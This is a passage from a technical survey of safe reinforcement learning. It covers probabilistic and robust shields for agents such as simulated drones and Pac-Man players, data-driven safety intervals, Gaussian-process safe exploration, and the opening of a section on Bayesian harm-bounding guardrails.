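They tested an absolute shield on a simulated drone that had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. They calculated the shield as if the second drone were trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee covers anything it might do. They trained agents with and without a pre-shield for about 120,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it had to learn to avoid the second drone by colliding with it.

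An agent trained this way may never learn to avoid collisions by itself, because the shield prevents them. The operator should therefore keep the shield on after training.

### Why checking each action does not limit the total risk

When no policy can rule out a violation, as with unbounded gusts, no shield can keep the probability of a violation at zero. A shield can instead allow actions with a small risk. Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps at or below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

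They give an example that shows the weakness of this rule. An agent makes four moves and may reach a bad state with probability at most 10%. For each move it can choose action A, which has no risk, or action B, which leads to the bad state with probability 10%. Before the first move, the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and keep its total risk at 10%. If the agent survives, the shield allows B again before the second move, for the same reason. An agent that chooses B every time reaches the bad state with probability

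$$1-0.9^4 = 34.39\%.$$

Each decision looks acceptable because the shield does not count the risks the agent has already survived, but the limit applies to the risk of the whole run, measured from the start.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. A shield could allow B only if the agent has not chosen it before, but they describe such policies as conservative and hard to compute. The shield could also forbid B altogether. That works here, but in other models the same principle can block every action, even when safe policies exist.

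The $\delta$-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, has the same weakness. It compares the risk of an action with that of the safest action available, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta\cdot \text{risk}(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{a'}\text{risk}(s,a').$$

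With $\delta=0.5$, an action may have up to twice the lowest possible risk. The shield therefore allows an action with an 80% risk when the lowest risk is 40%, but blocks any action with nonzero risk when the lowest is zero. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the constraint with high probability.

Such shields can still prevent many accidents. Jansen and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man for 300 episodes, with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. On a small map with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts on a larger map it rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16%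 to 71%.

### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues used a second drone task to study the effect of the threshold. The drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building, and in each cell of the grid the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it. They compared an unshielded agent with agents whose shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Training lasted about 400,000 steps.

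Agents with lower thresholds committed fewer violations during training. Agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of zero.

The routes help explain this result. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where the wind could easily push it into a building. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of zero, it had to fly all the way around them, which lowered its final reward. Allowing a small risk kept a good route available, while the shield still prevented the agent from exploring the worst routes.

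As in the four-move example, these thresholds do not limit the risk of a whole flight.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Keeping track of past risks would improve a shield, but would not always make it both safe and fully permissive. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield is both. Their theorem covers any shield that bases its decision on the agent's proposed choice and the run so far, including the agent's earlier choices and their probabilities.

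In a simple counterexample, the wind blows a drone into a left or a right courtyard, each with probability 50%. In either courtyard, the drone can land safely or take a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The risk limit is 50%.

| Policy | In the left courtyard | In the right courtyard | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land | Land | 0% |
| 2 | Shortcut | Land | 50% |
| 3 | Land | Shortcut | 50% |
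| 4 | Shortcut | Shortcut | 100% |

Suppose some shield is both safe and fully permissive. Policy 2 is within the limit, so the shield must allow the shortcut in the left courtyard. Policy 3 is also within the limit, so the shield must allow the shortcut in the right courtyard. But then it never interferes with policy 4, which always crashes. The shield is therefore not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

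Nothing in the run so far distinguishes policy 2 from policy 4, because they behave identically in the left courtyard and differ only in what they would have done in the right one. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because any policy that takes a risk in either courtyard is then unsafe.

Adding a random step at the start extends the proof to other risk limits. For a limit of 10%, the drone crashes at once with probability 5%, flies home with probability 85% and enters the courtyard problem with probability 10%. The total risk is then at most 10% exactly when the risk in the courtyard problem is at most 50%.

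The theorem does not apply to every MDP. For example, if no policy can exceed the limit, a shield that blocks nothing is both safe and fully permissive.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield observes only one of the possible runs, so it has to assume how the agent would behave in the others. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour there, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

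Let $v(s)$ be the lowest and $w(s)$ the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a bad state from $s$. A choice $d$ may be random, and $v(s,d)$ and $w(s,d)$ are the expected values of $v$ and $w$ after that choice. Let $\Pr(h_k)$ be the probability of the run up to step $k$. At step $t$, the optimistic shield allows the proposed choice if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big[v(s_k,d_k)-v(s_k)\big]\;\le\;p-v(s_0).$$

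The left-hand side is the risk that the agent's choices on this run have added to the lowest possible risk. The pessimistic shield instead adds up how far the choices have reduced the highest possible risk, and allows the proposed choice if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big[w(s_k)-w(s_k,d_k)\big]\;\ge\;w(s_0)-p.$$

When either shield blocks a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

In the four-move example, the optimistic shield lets the agent choose B at the start, which adds a risk of 0.1. A second B would add $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield starts with the highest possible risk, 0.3439, and blocks B for the first three moves. By then, the agent's safe moves have reduced the highest possible risk to 0.1, so the shield allows B for the last move.

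In the courtyard example, the optimistic shield allows both shortcuts because taking one and landing in the other courtyard carries a risk of exactly 50%, even though a drone that takes both always crashes. The pessimistic shield allows neither. Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through, while the pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the risk limit but may block safe ones.

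A saturated shield keeps every policy within the limit and could not allow any more policies without losing that guarantee. In the courtyard example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only on the left and another only on the right. A third allows it with probability up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. None of them is more permissive than the others, so the designer has to decide which policies matter most.

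Saturated shields always exist, but the proof does not provide a way to compute one. Heck and colleagues get closer to one in steps. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a list of choices that an agent has made or wanted to make. They add a choice if even the most dangerous policy the expanded shield would allow stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing the left shortcut first leaves too little of the permitted risk to allow the right shortcut.

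The list can come from earlier logs (offline) or from the agent's current training (online). The online shield blocks each new risky choice the first time and can allow it only from the next episode. Without this delay, the shield would allow the left shortcut whenever the wind blew the drone left and the right shortcut whenever it blew the drone right, so the first flight would be certain to crash.

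### How the shields perform

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on a drone delivery task with obstacles and a zone where other drones might cause a crash. The table gives the results on a 13-by-8 grid for an agent trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of a crash, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive $\delta$-shield limits the difference from the lowest risk instead of the ratio.

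| Shield | Limit 1% | Limit 5% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%; all | 24.0%; all | 24.0%; all |
| Absolute | 0%; 20.7% | 0%; 20.7% | 0%; 20.7% |
| Additive $\delta$-shield | 0.1%; 21.1% | 0.1%; 21.1% | 24.0%; all |
| Online | 0.9%; 21.4% | 4.9%; 25.4% | 16.0%; 53.8% |
| Offline | 1.0%; 21.8% | 5.0%; 25.9% | 20.0%; 65.6% |

At the 20% limit, the $\delta$-shield allowed every action and the drone exceeded the limit. The offline shield used the full 20% and allowed about three times as many choices as the absolute shield. At the 1% limit, its gain over the absolute shield was only about one percentage point.

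The additive $\delta$-shield failed badly on a task in which a device must serve requests before its battery runs out. With a risk limit of 1%, the agent's risk was 47.9%, the same as without a shield. But the additive shield sometimes did better than the safe shields. On a larger drone grid with a limit of 20%, it allowed 91.5% of choices at a risk of 13.9%, while the offline shield allowed 74.3%. However, its rule does not guarantee such a result, so the user has to calculate the risk separately for each agent.

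The pessimistic shield was as restrictive in practice as the absolute shield. The optimistic shield, which is also unsafe, had no advantage over the additive $\delta$-shield on these tasks.

The online and offline shields depend on earlier examples of similar behaviour. When an agent acted at random on the smaller drone grid, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of choices at every limit, no more than the absolute shield. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a sequence of choices, so approving one sequence rarely helps later. In most of the other cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second.

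### Adding a risk budget to the state

A shield can avoid the courtyard problem if the agent tells it in advance how much risk it intends to take in each courtyard. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield around this idea. They add a number $q$ to the state, which is the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The method works as follows:

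1. Before training, compute an upper bound $u(s)$ on the lowest possible risk from each state. Interval iteration provides suitable bounds. For a bad state, $u(s)=1$.
2. Start each episode with a budget equal to the risk limit, $q=p$.
3. At each step, the agent chooses an action $a$ and also declares a budget $q(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$.
4. The shield accepts this choice only if
$$q(s')\ge u(s')\ \text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q.$$
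5. The environment moves to one of the next states, and the budget declared for that state becomes the new $q$.

If the agent randomises between actions, the expected budget over all of them must be at most $q$.

The first condition prevents the agent from declaring a risk budget it cannot meet. In the earlier street example, the lowest possible risk in the alley was 52.6%, so the agent cannot declare a budget of 10% there. The second condition prevents it from creating extra risk by dividing its budget. At least one choice is always acceptable, because some action does not raise the bounds $u$ in expectation.

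The safety proof uses the certificate argument from model checking. The budget is never negative and does not rise in expectation. It is 1 in every bad state, because $u$ is 1 there and a probability cannot exceed 1. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is therefore at most the initial budget, $p$.

In the four-move example, the initial budget is 0.1. If the agent chooses B, it reaches the bad state with probability 0.1, and that state needs a budget of 1, so B uses the whole initial budget. The next ordinary state must then have a budget of zero, and the agent must choose A from then on. If it chooses A first, it keeps the budget of 0.1 for later. With an initial budget of 0.19, it could choose B twice, because the budget after the first B would be $(0.19-0.1)/0.9=0.1$.

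### Why the theorem still holds

In the courtyard example, the drone starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the wind blows, it has to declare a budget for each courtyard, and the average of the two may not exceed 0.5. Under policy 2, it declares 1 for the left and 0 for the right, and under policy 3 it does the opposite. The shield accepts both policies. Under policy 4, it would have to declare 1 for each, an average of 1, so the shield rejects that policy.

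This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive no such declaration. When the drone reaches the left courtyard, the shield can tell from the budget whether the agent has given up the shortcut on the right, which it could not tell from the run alone.

When the transition probabilities are known and the bounds $u(s)$ are exact, the shield also allows every safe policy, because such a policy can declare its own future risk in each possible next state as the budget for that state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends both properties to robust MDPs, which give only a set of possible values for the transition probabilities. Under mild assumptions, its shield allows exactly the policies that stay within the limit in the worst case. If the sets come from sampled data, the policies it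 allows are safe in the real environment only with high confidence, and it may block some safe policies, though fewer as the data grow.

This solution is hard to apply to an existing policy, because declaring the right budgets requires knowing the policy's risk in every possible future. The shields of Heck and colleagues work with any policy as it is. An agent can instead be trained to choose budgets along with actions, but this gives it more to learn. The agent also has to observe its budget, because the same street may be acceptable with a budget of 6% and forbidden with one of 5%.

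Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall trained agents in this way with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. In one task, an agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid without falling into lava. It had a 4% chance of moving in a random direction at each step, and the risk limit was 1%. In another task, the agent played Pac-Man against one ghost for up to 1,000 steps, with the same risk limit. The safety model for Pac-Man left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states.

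The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training on every task, and on the grid tasks they earned the maximum reward or close to it. They learned much more slowly than unshielded PPO on the lava tasks, where the direct route is too dangerous and the agent has to find another. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, appeared to learn the constraint but did not earn a good reward on every task.

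### Shielding without a model

The risk-budget shield requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces them with a learned estimate. The ProSh algorithm trains a neural network, called a critic, to predict the lowest expected future cost after each action. Its budget is an expected total of discounted costs instead of a probability.

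The agent proposes a random choice between actions, with a budget for each. If a budget is lower than the critic's estimate of the lowest cost after that action, the shield raises it to the estimate. If the average budget then exceeds the limit, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimate, with just enough probability to bring the average back within the limit. If the current budget is already below that lowest estimate, the agent must take that action.

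The guarantee depends on the critic. Let $\Delta$ be its largest error over all states and actions, $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs and $x_0$ the initial budget. Provided that $x_0$ is not below the critic's own estimate of the lowest possible cost, the expected cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, so with an initial budget of 10, the theorem guarantees only that the expected cost is at most 30. To keep the addition below 1, the error must be below 0.005, even for actions the agent has never tried, where it cannot measure the error. Early in training, when the critic has seen little data, the theorem may guarantee almost nothing.

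The ProSh paper proves that the algorithm can approach the best possible reward, but the proof covers only environments without randomness. This is because the agent no longer decides how to divide its budget among the possible next states. Each state's budget is its lowest estimated cost plus a surplus that is the same for every state. Ignoring discounting, both courtyards in the earlier example would receive a budget of 0.5. The drone could take each shortcut half the time, but it could not reserve its whole risk budget for the left courtyard, even if only the left shortcut earned a reward.

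Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. On two tasks with a speed limit, its cost stayed within the budget of 10 throughout training. On two tasks in which a robot circles inside a boundary, its cost stayed within the budget only after an initial period. On the last two, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the budget was 5. ProSh's average cost was mostly below that, but the variation between seeds extended above it. Only PPO-Saute reliably stayed within the budget on these two tasks, and it earned almost no reward.

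## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics must be learned from data?

A shield needs transition probabilities, but engineers often have only measurements. They might count how often the wind pushes a drone off course in each part of a map and use the observed frequencies as the model. Sampling error can make such a shield unsafe. If an action causes a crash 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten trials will include no crash, and the shield will then treat the action as risk-free.

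A more careful approach replaces each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then allows only behaviour that is safe for every combination of values in the intervals.

### From samples to a shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues develop this approach in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method assumes a finite number of safety-relevant states and a simulator that can sample any action in any state. It has five steps:

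1. Sample every action in every state many times and count the next states.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each next state, with an error allowance of $\tau$.
3. Form a robust MDP from all the transition probabilities that fit the intervals. If there are $\psi$ intervals, the union bound implies that they all contain the true values with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$.
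4. Compute an upper bound $u(s)$ on the lowest achievable risk from each state, assuming that an adversary picks the worst probabilities at every step. The bound is 1 for bad states, and for other states it must satisfy
$$u(s)\;\ge\;\min_a\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,u(s'),$$
where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$.
5. Build a risk-budget shield from these bounds. As before, the agent declares a budget $q(s')\ge u(s')$ for every possible next state. The expected budget must now stay within the current budget $q$ even for the worst probabilities:
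$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,q(s')\;\le\;q.$$

The program can easily find the worst distribution by giving each next state its lower probability limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. This method treats every model in the robust MDP alike, whereas a Bayesian method would weight them by plausibility.

The soundness theorem applies if the robust MDP contains the true MDP and the bound for the starting state is at most the risk limit $p$. Every policy the shield allows then violates the specification with probability at most $p$ in the true MDP. The shield takes the maximum over a set of probabilities that includes the true ones, so the expected budget cannot rise in the true MDP. The certificate argument from model checking then gives the bound $p$.

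With $\psi\tau=0.05$, the confidence is 95%. This confidence applies to all the policies the agent tries during and after training, so changing the policy does not require new tests. But if an interval misses the true value, the guarantee may fail for every flight that uses the shield.

### How much data the intervals need

Suppose the drone has tried an action 100 times in some state and never hit the wall. A two-sided 95% interval allows an error of 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit on the probability of hitting the wall is

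$$1-0.025^{1/100}\approx 3.6\%.$$

If 1,000 intervals must hold together with 95% confidence, each has an allowance of only 0.005%, half of it for the upper end. The limit becomes

$$1-0.000025^{1/100}\approx 10\%.$$

The shield must therefore allow for a 10% risk from an action that has not failed in 100 samples. With 10,000 samples, this limit falls to about 0.1%. The number of intervals affects the limit much less. A grid of 225 cells with five actions has 253,125 conceivable transitions, and covering all of them would raise the 100-sample limit only from 10% to 15%.

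Errors in different intervals can compound. In the earlier street example, turning back led to the alley with probability 10%, and flying out of the alley hit the wall with probability 50%. Suppose the operator knows which transitions are possible but must estimate the six uncertain probabilities, and the observed frequencies equal the true ones. At 95% joint confidence, the worst-case risk from the street is as follows.

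| Samples per action | Highest plausible chance of entering the alley | Highest plausible chance of hitting the wall from the alley | Worst-case risk from the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 63% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 54% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 51% | 5.9% |
| Exact model | 10% | 50% | 5.3% |

If a flight starts in the street with a risk limit of 6%, a safe policy exists, but 1,000 samples per action are too few to build a shield. With 10,000 samples, a shield exists but leaves the agent little freedom.

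### Transitions that never appeared in the data

The street example assumed that the operator knew which transitions were possible. Without this knowledge, any state could follow any other, and no number of samples can reduce the upper limit on a transition's probability to zero. For example, the data could not rule out a tiny chance, at each step, that a drone parked at its depot ends up in the wall. With an upper limit of 0.1% per step, the worst-case risk is about 45% over a 600-step flight and 100% over an unlimited one. A shield for an unlimited flight would then be impossible, however much data the operator collected.

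*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with repeated coin tosses. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it cannot. A finite run of tails cannot distinguish the two cases.

One solution is to supply the graph of possible transitions from physical knowledge, for example that the drone cannot cross ten cells in a second. Another is to assume that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) used this second assumption for systems without actions. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave methods for MDPs under either assumption.

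If every possible outcome has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, not seeing an outcome in many samples is evidence that it is impossible. When $p_{\min}$ is 5%, for example, the probability that a given possible outcome does not appear in 207 samples is below 0.0025%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the outcomes seen so far. If the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, too little probability is left for another outcome.

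With $p_{\min}=5\%$ and the error allowance from the 1,000-interval example, this test requires 207 samples if the same outcome occurs every time. It requires about 2,400 if two outcomes occur in a ratio of nine to one, because the lower limits on both probabilities are then below the true values. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, even the simplest case requires more than 10 million samples. The data cannot confirm the assumption that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. If a dangerous gust has a lower probability, the test may wrongly exclude it.

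### Experiments with robust shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man with one ghost. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, required 95% confidence, and trained with three random seeds. They compared robust shields, with and without a known graph, against a shield built from the observed frequencies and one built from the true probabilities.

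The shield built from observed frequencies often broke the risk limit at small and moderate sample sizes, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit, but their agents earned less at small sample sizes, and in some cases, such as the slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were too wide to build a shield. As the number of samples grew, these agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities.

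These tests could detect a badly unsafe shield but could not confirm a low risk, so the case for safety at low risk limits depends on the theorem. Each evaluation used 15 episodes. Even with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability would be 18%. Pooling the three seeds would give 45 episodes and a bound of 6.4% on the average risk of the three policies. The risk limit was 50% in four of the six environments, where 15 episodes are informative, but it was 5% in ordinary Pac-Man and 1% in one grid task. A policy with a 10% risk, ten times the limit in that grid task, would still complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five.

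A further theorem bounds how much reward the agent can lose because of the shield, and this loss vanishes as the intervals shrink. With finite data, the bound can be too large to be useful. For undiscounted rewards, it depends on how long a run takes to fail or become permanently safe, and the general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states.

The amount of sampling is also a practical problem. Sampling each of the five actions 20,000 times in each of the grid's 225 cells takes 22.5 million steps. At one step per second, a real drone would need about 260 days and would have to try every dangerous action thousands of times. A simulator avoids real crashes, but the guarantee then applies to the real drone only if the simulator's probabilities are correct.

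### Collecting data safely, and more than once

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds worst-case shields from a fixed dataset, without new trials. Actions that are rare in the data get wide intervals, so the shield is likely to block them.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield while the agent learns, because they object that gathering data first and shielding later leaves the first stage unprotected. They assume the MDP's graph is known. But if the first shield is too strict, the agent cannot gather the data that would relax it. For example, if the interval for an action's risk is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, so the interval never shrinks. An optimistic shield uses the lower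 end and allows the action, which yields data but may break the limit. Their shields also ignore risks the agent has already survived, so they would not bound the total risk of a run even if each action's risk were known exactly.

Repeatedly updating a model can weaken its guarantee, just as extending a test after promising early results can. For example, an operator might keep collecting data until a shield exists. Kueffner and colleagues show that, for some stopping rules of this kind, the final interval excludes the true value with probability 1. They found this error in most earlier work on learning MDPs for model checking, where it invalidates the proofs.

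Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so they can stop sampling at any time without dividing the error allowance between attempts. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method, partly because of tighter intervals. But their procedure explores unsafe states, so it too needs a simulator or a setting where failures do no harm.

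### Extending a known safe region

An agent that estimates the dynamics separately for each state learns nothing about a state until it has been there, and in a continuous environment it may never visit exactly the same state twice. Methods for safe exploration therefore assume that the dynamics are smooth, so that measurements in safe states also provide information about neighbouring states.

Suppose a drone passes a building at 8 metres per second, and its sensor shows that it stays 3 metres clear of the buffer, with an error of at most 0.5 metres. If each extra metre per second reduces the clearance by at most 0.5 metres, the drone can safely fly at up to 13 metres per second. It can then measure its clearance at a higher speed and extend the safe range again. In general, if a safety measure $f$ must stay above $h$, its rate of change is at most $L$ and the measurement error is at most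 $E$, a measurement $y$ at setting $x$ shows that every setting $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,|x'-x|\;\ge\;h$$

is safe. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If the true rate of change were 1 metre instead of 0.5, the same calculation could send the drone 2.5 metres into the buffer.

Gaussian processes use smoothness in a more detailed way. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that turns noisy measurements of an unknown function into a prediction $\mu_n(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ for every input $x$. The standard deviation is small near the $n$ measurements and larger further away. A formula chosen in advance, the kernel, determines how closely the values at two inputs are related. Safety proofs need a band around the prediction that contains the whole function at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$:

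$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x)\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } n.$$

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend the multiplier

$$\beta_n=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(I+K_n/\lambda)}{\delta}}.$$

Here $R$ bounds the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, and the matrix $K_n$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of measured inputs. The constant $B$ must be at least the norm of $f$ in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm is large for functions that change sharply, so choosing $B$ means assuming how smooth $f$ is.

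### From a stable pendulum to ActSafe

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to learning a system's dynamics. Its example is a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. The motor is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it leans too far. The agent starts with a rough model and a policy that works for small angles.

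Safety here means staying in the region of attraction, the states from which the policy always brings the pendulum back upright. The proof uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the upright position and positive elsewhere, like the height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from a state with $v\le c$ leads to a lower value of $v$, the pendulum can never leave that region and must eventually reach the bottom. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the algorithm requires a decrease even at the upper end of the confidence band. It checks this condition on a grid of states, with an extra margin that covers the points in between. It then repeats the following steps:

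1. Improve the policy and find the largest value of $c$ for which the check succeeds.
2. List the trial actions after which $v$ stays at or below $c$, even at the upper end of the band.
3. Try the one whose outcome is most uncertain, then return to the safe policy.
4. Update the Gaussian process with the result.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no trial ever leaves the true region of attraction. The theorem also guarantees that the idealised algorithm eventually explores about as much as an agent that knew the effect of its safe actions on $v$ to within a small error. This exploration guarantee assumes that the agent can reach any state in the safe region to take a measurement.

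In simulation, the pendulum never fell, and the safe region grew considerably after 50 measurements. But Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta_n$ at 2 because the theoretical value made learning slow. The confidence bounds then hold for each state separately, not for all states jointly as the theorem requires. Checking a grid also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that works with whole episodes and a limit on expected cost. It starts from a set of policies known to be safe and evaluates any other policy by its highest expected cost under all the dynamics that fit the confidence band. In the first phase, it chooses safe policies that visit the most uncertain states, because learning more about them lets it add more policies to the safe set. In the second phase, it maximises reward within that set.

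If the dynamics have a bounded RKHS norm and the other smoothness assumptions hold, every policy used during learning meets the cost limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. The limit applies to an average, so individual episodes can still exceed it. The proof also gives a number of episodes after which the policy is nearly the best that can be reached safely. That number includes a factor of $T^6$, where $T$ is the number of steps per episode, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by at least 64.

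ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole. A variant that used only the average prediction did incur costs, though it ended with a higher reward. Gaussian processes were impractical for tasks with camera images, so As and colleagues used a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The theorem does not cover this version. The agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement, and afterwards it still violated the constraints sometimes, though much less than the competing algorithms.

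Later work strengthens the guarantees or simplifies the computations. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that the constraints hold at every step, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. Vignola and colleagues draw random functions from the Gaussian process and require a policy to be safe for all of them. With enough functions, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. A formal guarantee can require a very large number of functions, and their experiments used far fewer.

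### What happens when the smoothness bound is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested how a wrong bound affects SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm that tunes a controller while trying to avoid unsafe settings. They ran it 10,000 times on the same artificial function with different random noise. With $\delta=0.01$, at most about 100 runs should be unsafe if the confidence bands are valid.

| Confidence band | Runs with an unsafe trial |
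|---|---|
| True RKHS norm | 0 |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5, a quarter of the true value | 1,338 |
| $\beta_n$ fixed at 2 | 2,862 |

The last row matters most in practice because fixed multipliers are common. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid multiplier.

The valid formula requires a value for $B$, and they found no way to derive one from ordinary engineering knowledge. If the value is very large, the band may become so wide that the agent can never extend its safe set. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, show the effects of assuming too small and too large a value on a function with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1, and did not find the best setting in the available time when it assumed 25.

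Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and uses a high value among their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low twice. The method also tuned a controller for a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of them unsafe. But its proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, and nobody can check this for a real machine.

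The difficulty is greatest at the edge of the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. At $a=0.9999$ the state slowly settles, while at $a=1.0001$ it grows exponentially. Measurements on the stable side can look smooth and show little sign of the change.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next. It judges which settings are safe using only the Lipschitz rule from the drone example. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, even if the Gaussian process is badly wrong. An engineer can sometimes derive $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. Estimating $L$ by experiment is circular, because the experiments would have to be safe before $L$ was known.

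## Can harm be bounded without knowing which theory of the world is true?

The intervals and Gaussian processes of the previous section describe uncertainty within one kind of model, such as a finite MDP or a smooth function. An agent's data may also fit rival theories that differ on what is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to bound the risk of an action in this case. The agent keeps a list of complete theories of the world and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Before each action, a guardrail, which works like a shield, computes an upper bound on the probability of harm under the true theory and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold.

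They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails when that member is in the minority. Following the most pessimistic member is always safe, but one far-fetched theory can then veto every action. They propose following the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible.

### Theories, evidence and harm

A theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Theory $i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$. After observations $z_{1:t}$, to which it gave probability $P_i(z_{1:t})$, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability:

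$$P(i\mid z_{1:t})=\frac{P(i)\,P_i(z_{1:t})}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(z_{1:t})}.$$

The list of theories may be infinite, but it must be countable and include the true theory, $i^*$, with a prior above zero.

Harm is an event that either happens or does not. Theory $i$ gives it probability $h_i(x)$ in a context $x$, such as the drone's current state and proposed action. The theories might describe different wind patterns around buildings, and harm might mean entering the buffer. The aim is to bound $h_{i^*}(x)$, the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing $i^*$.

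### How far the true theory's posterior can fall

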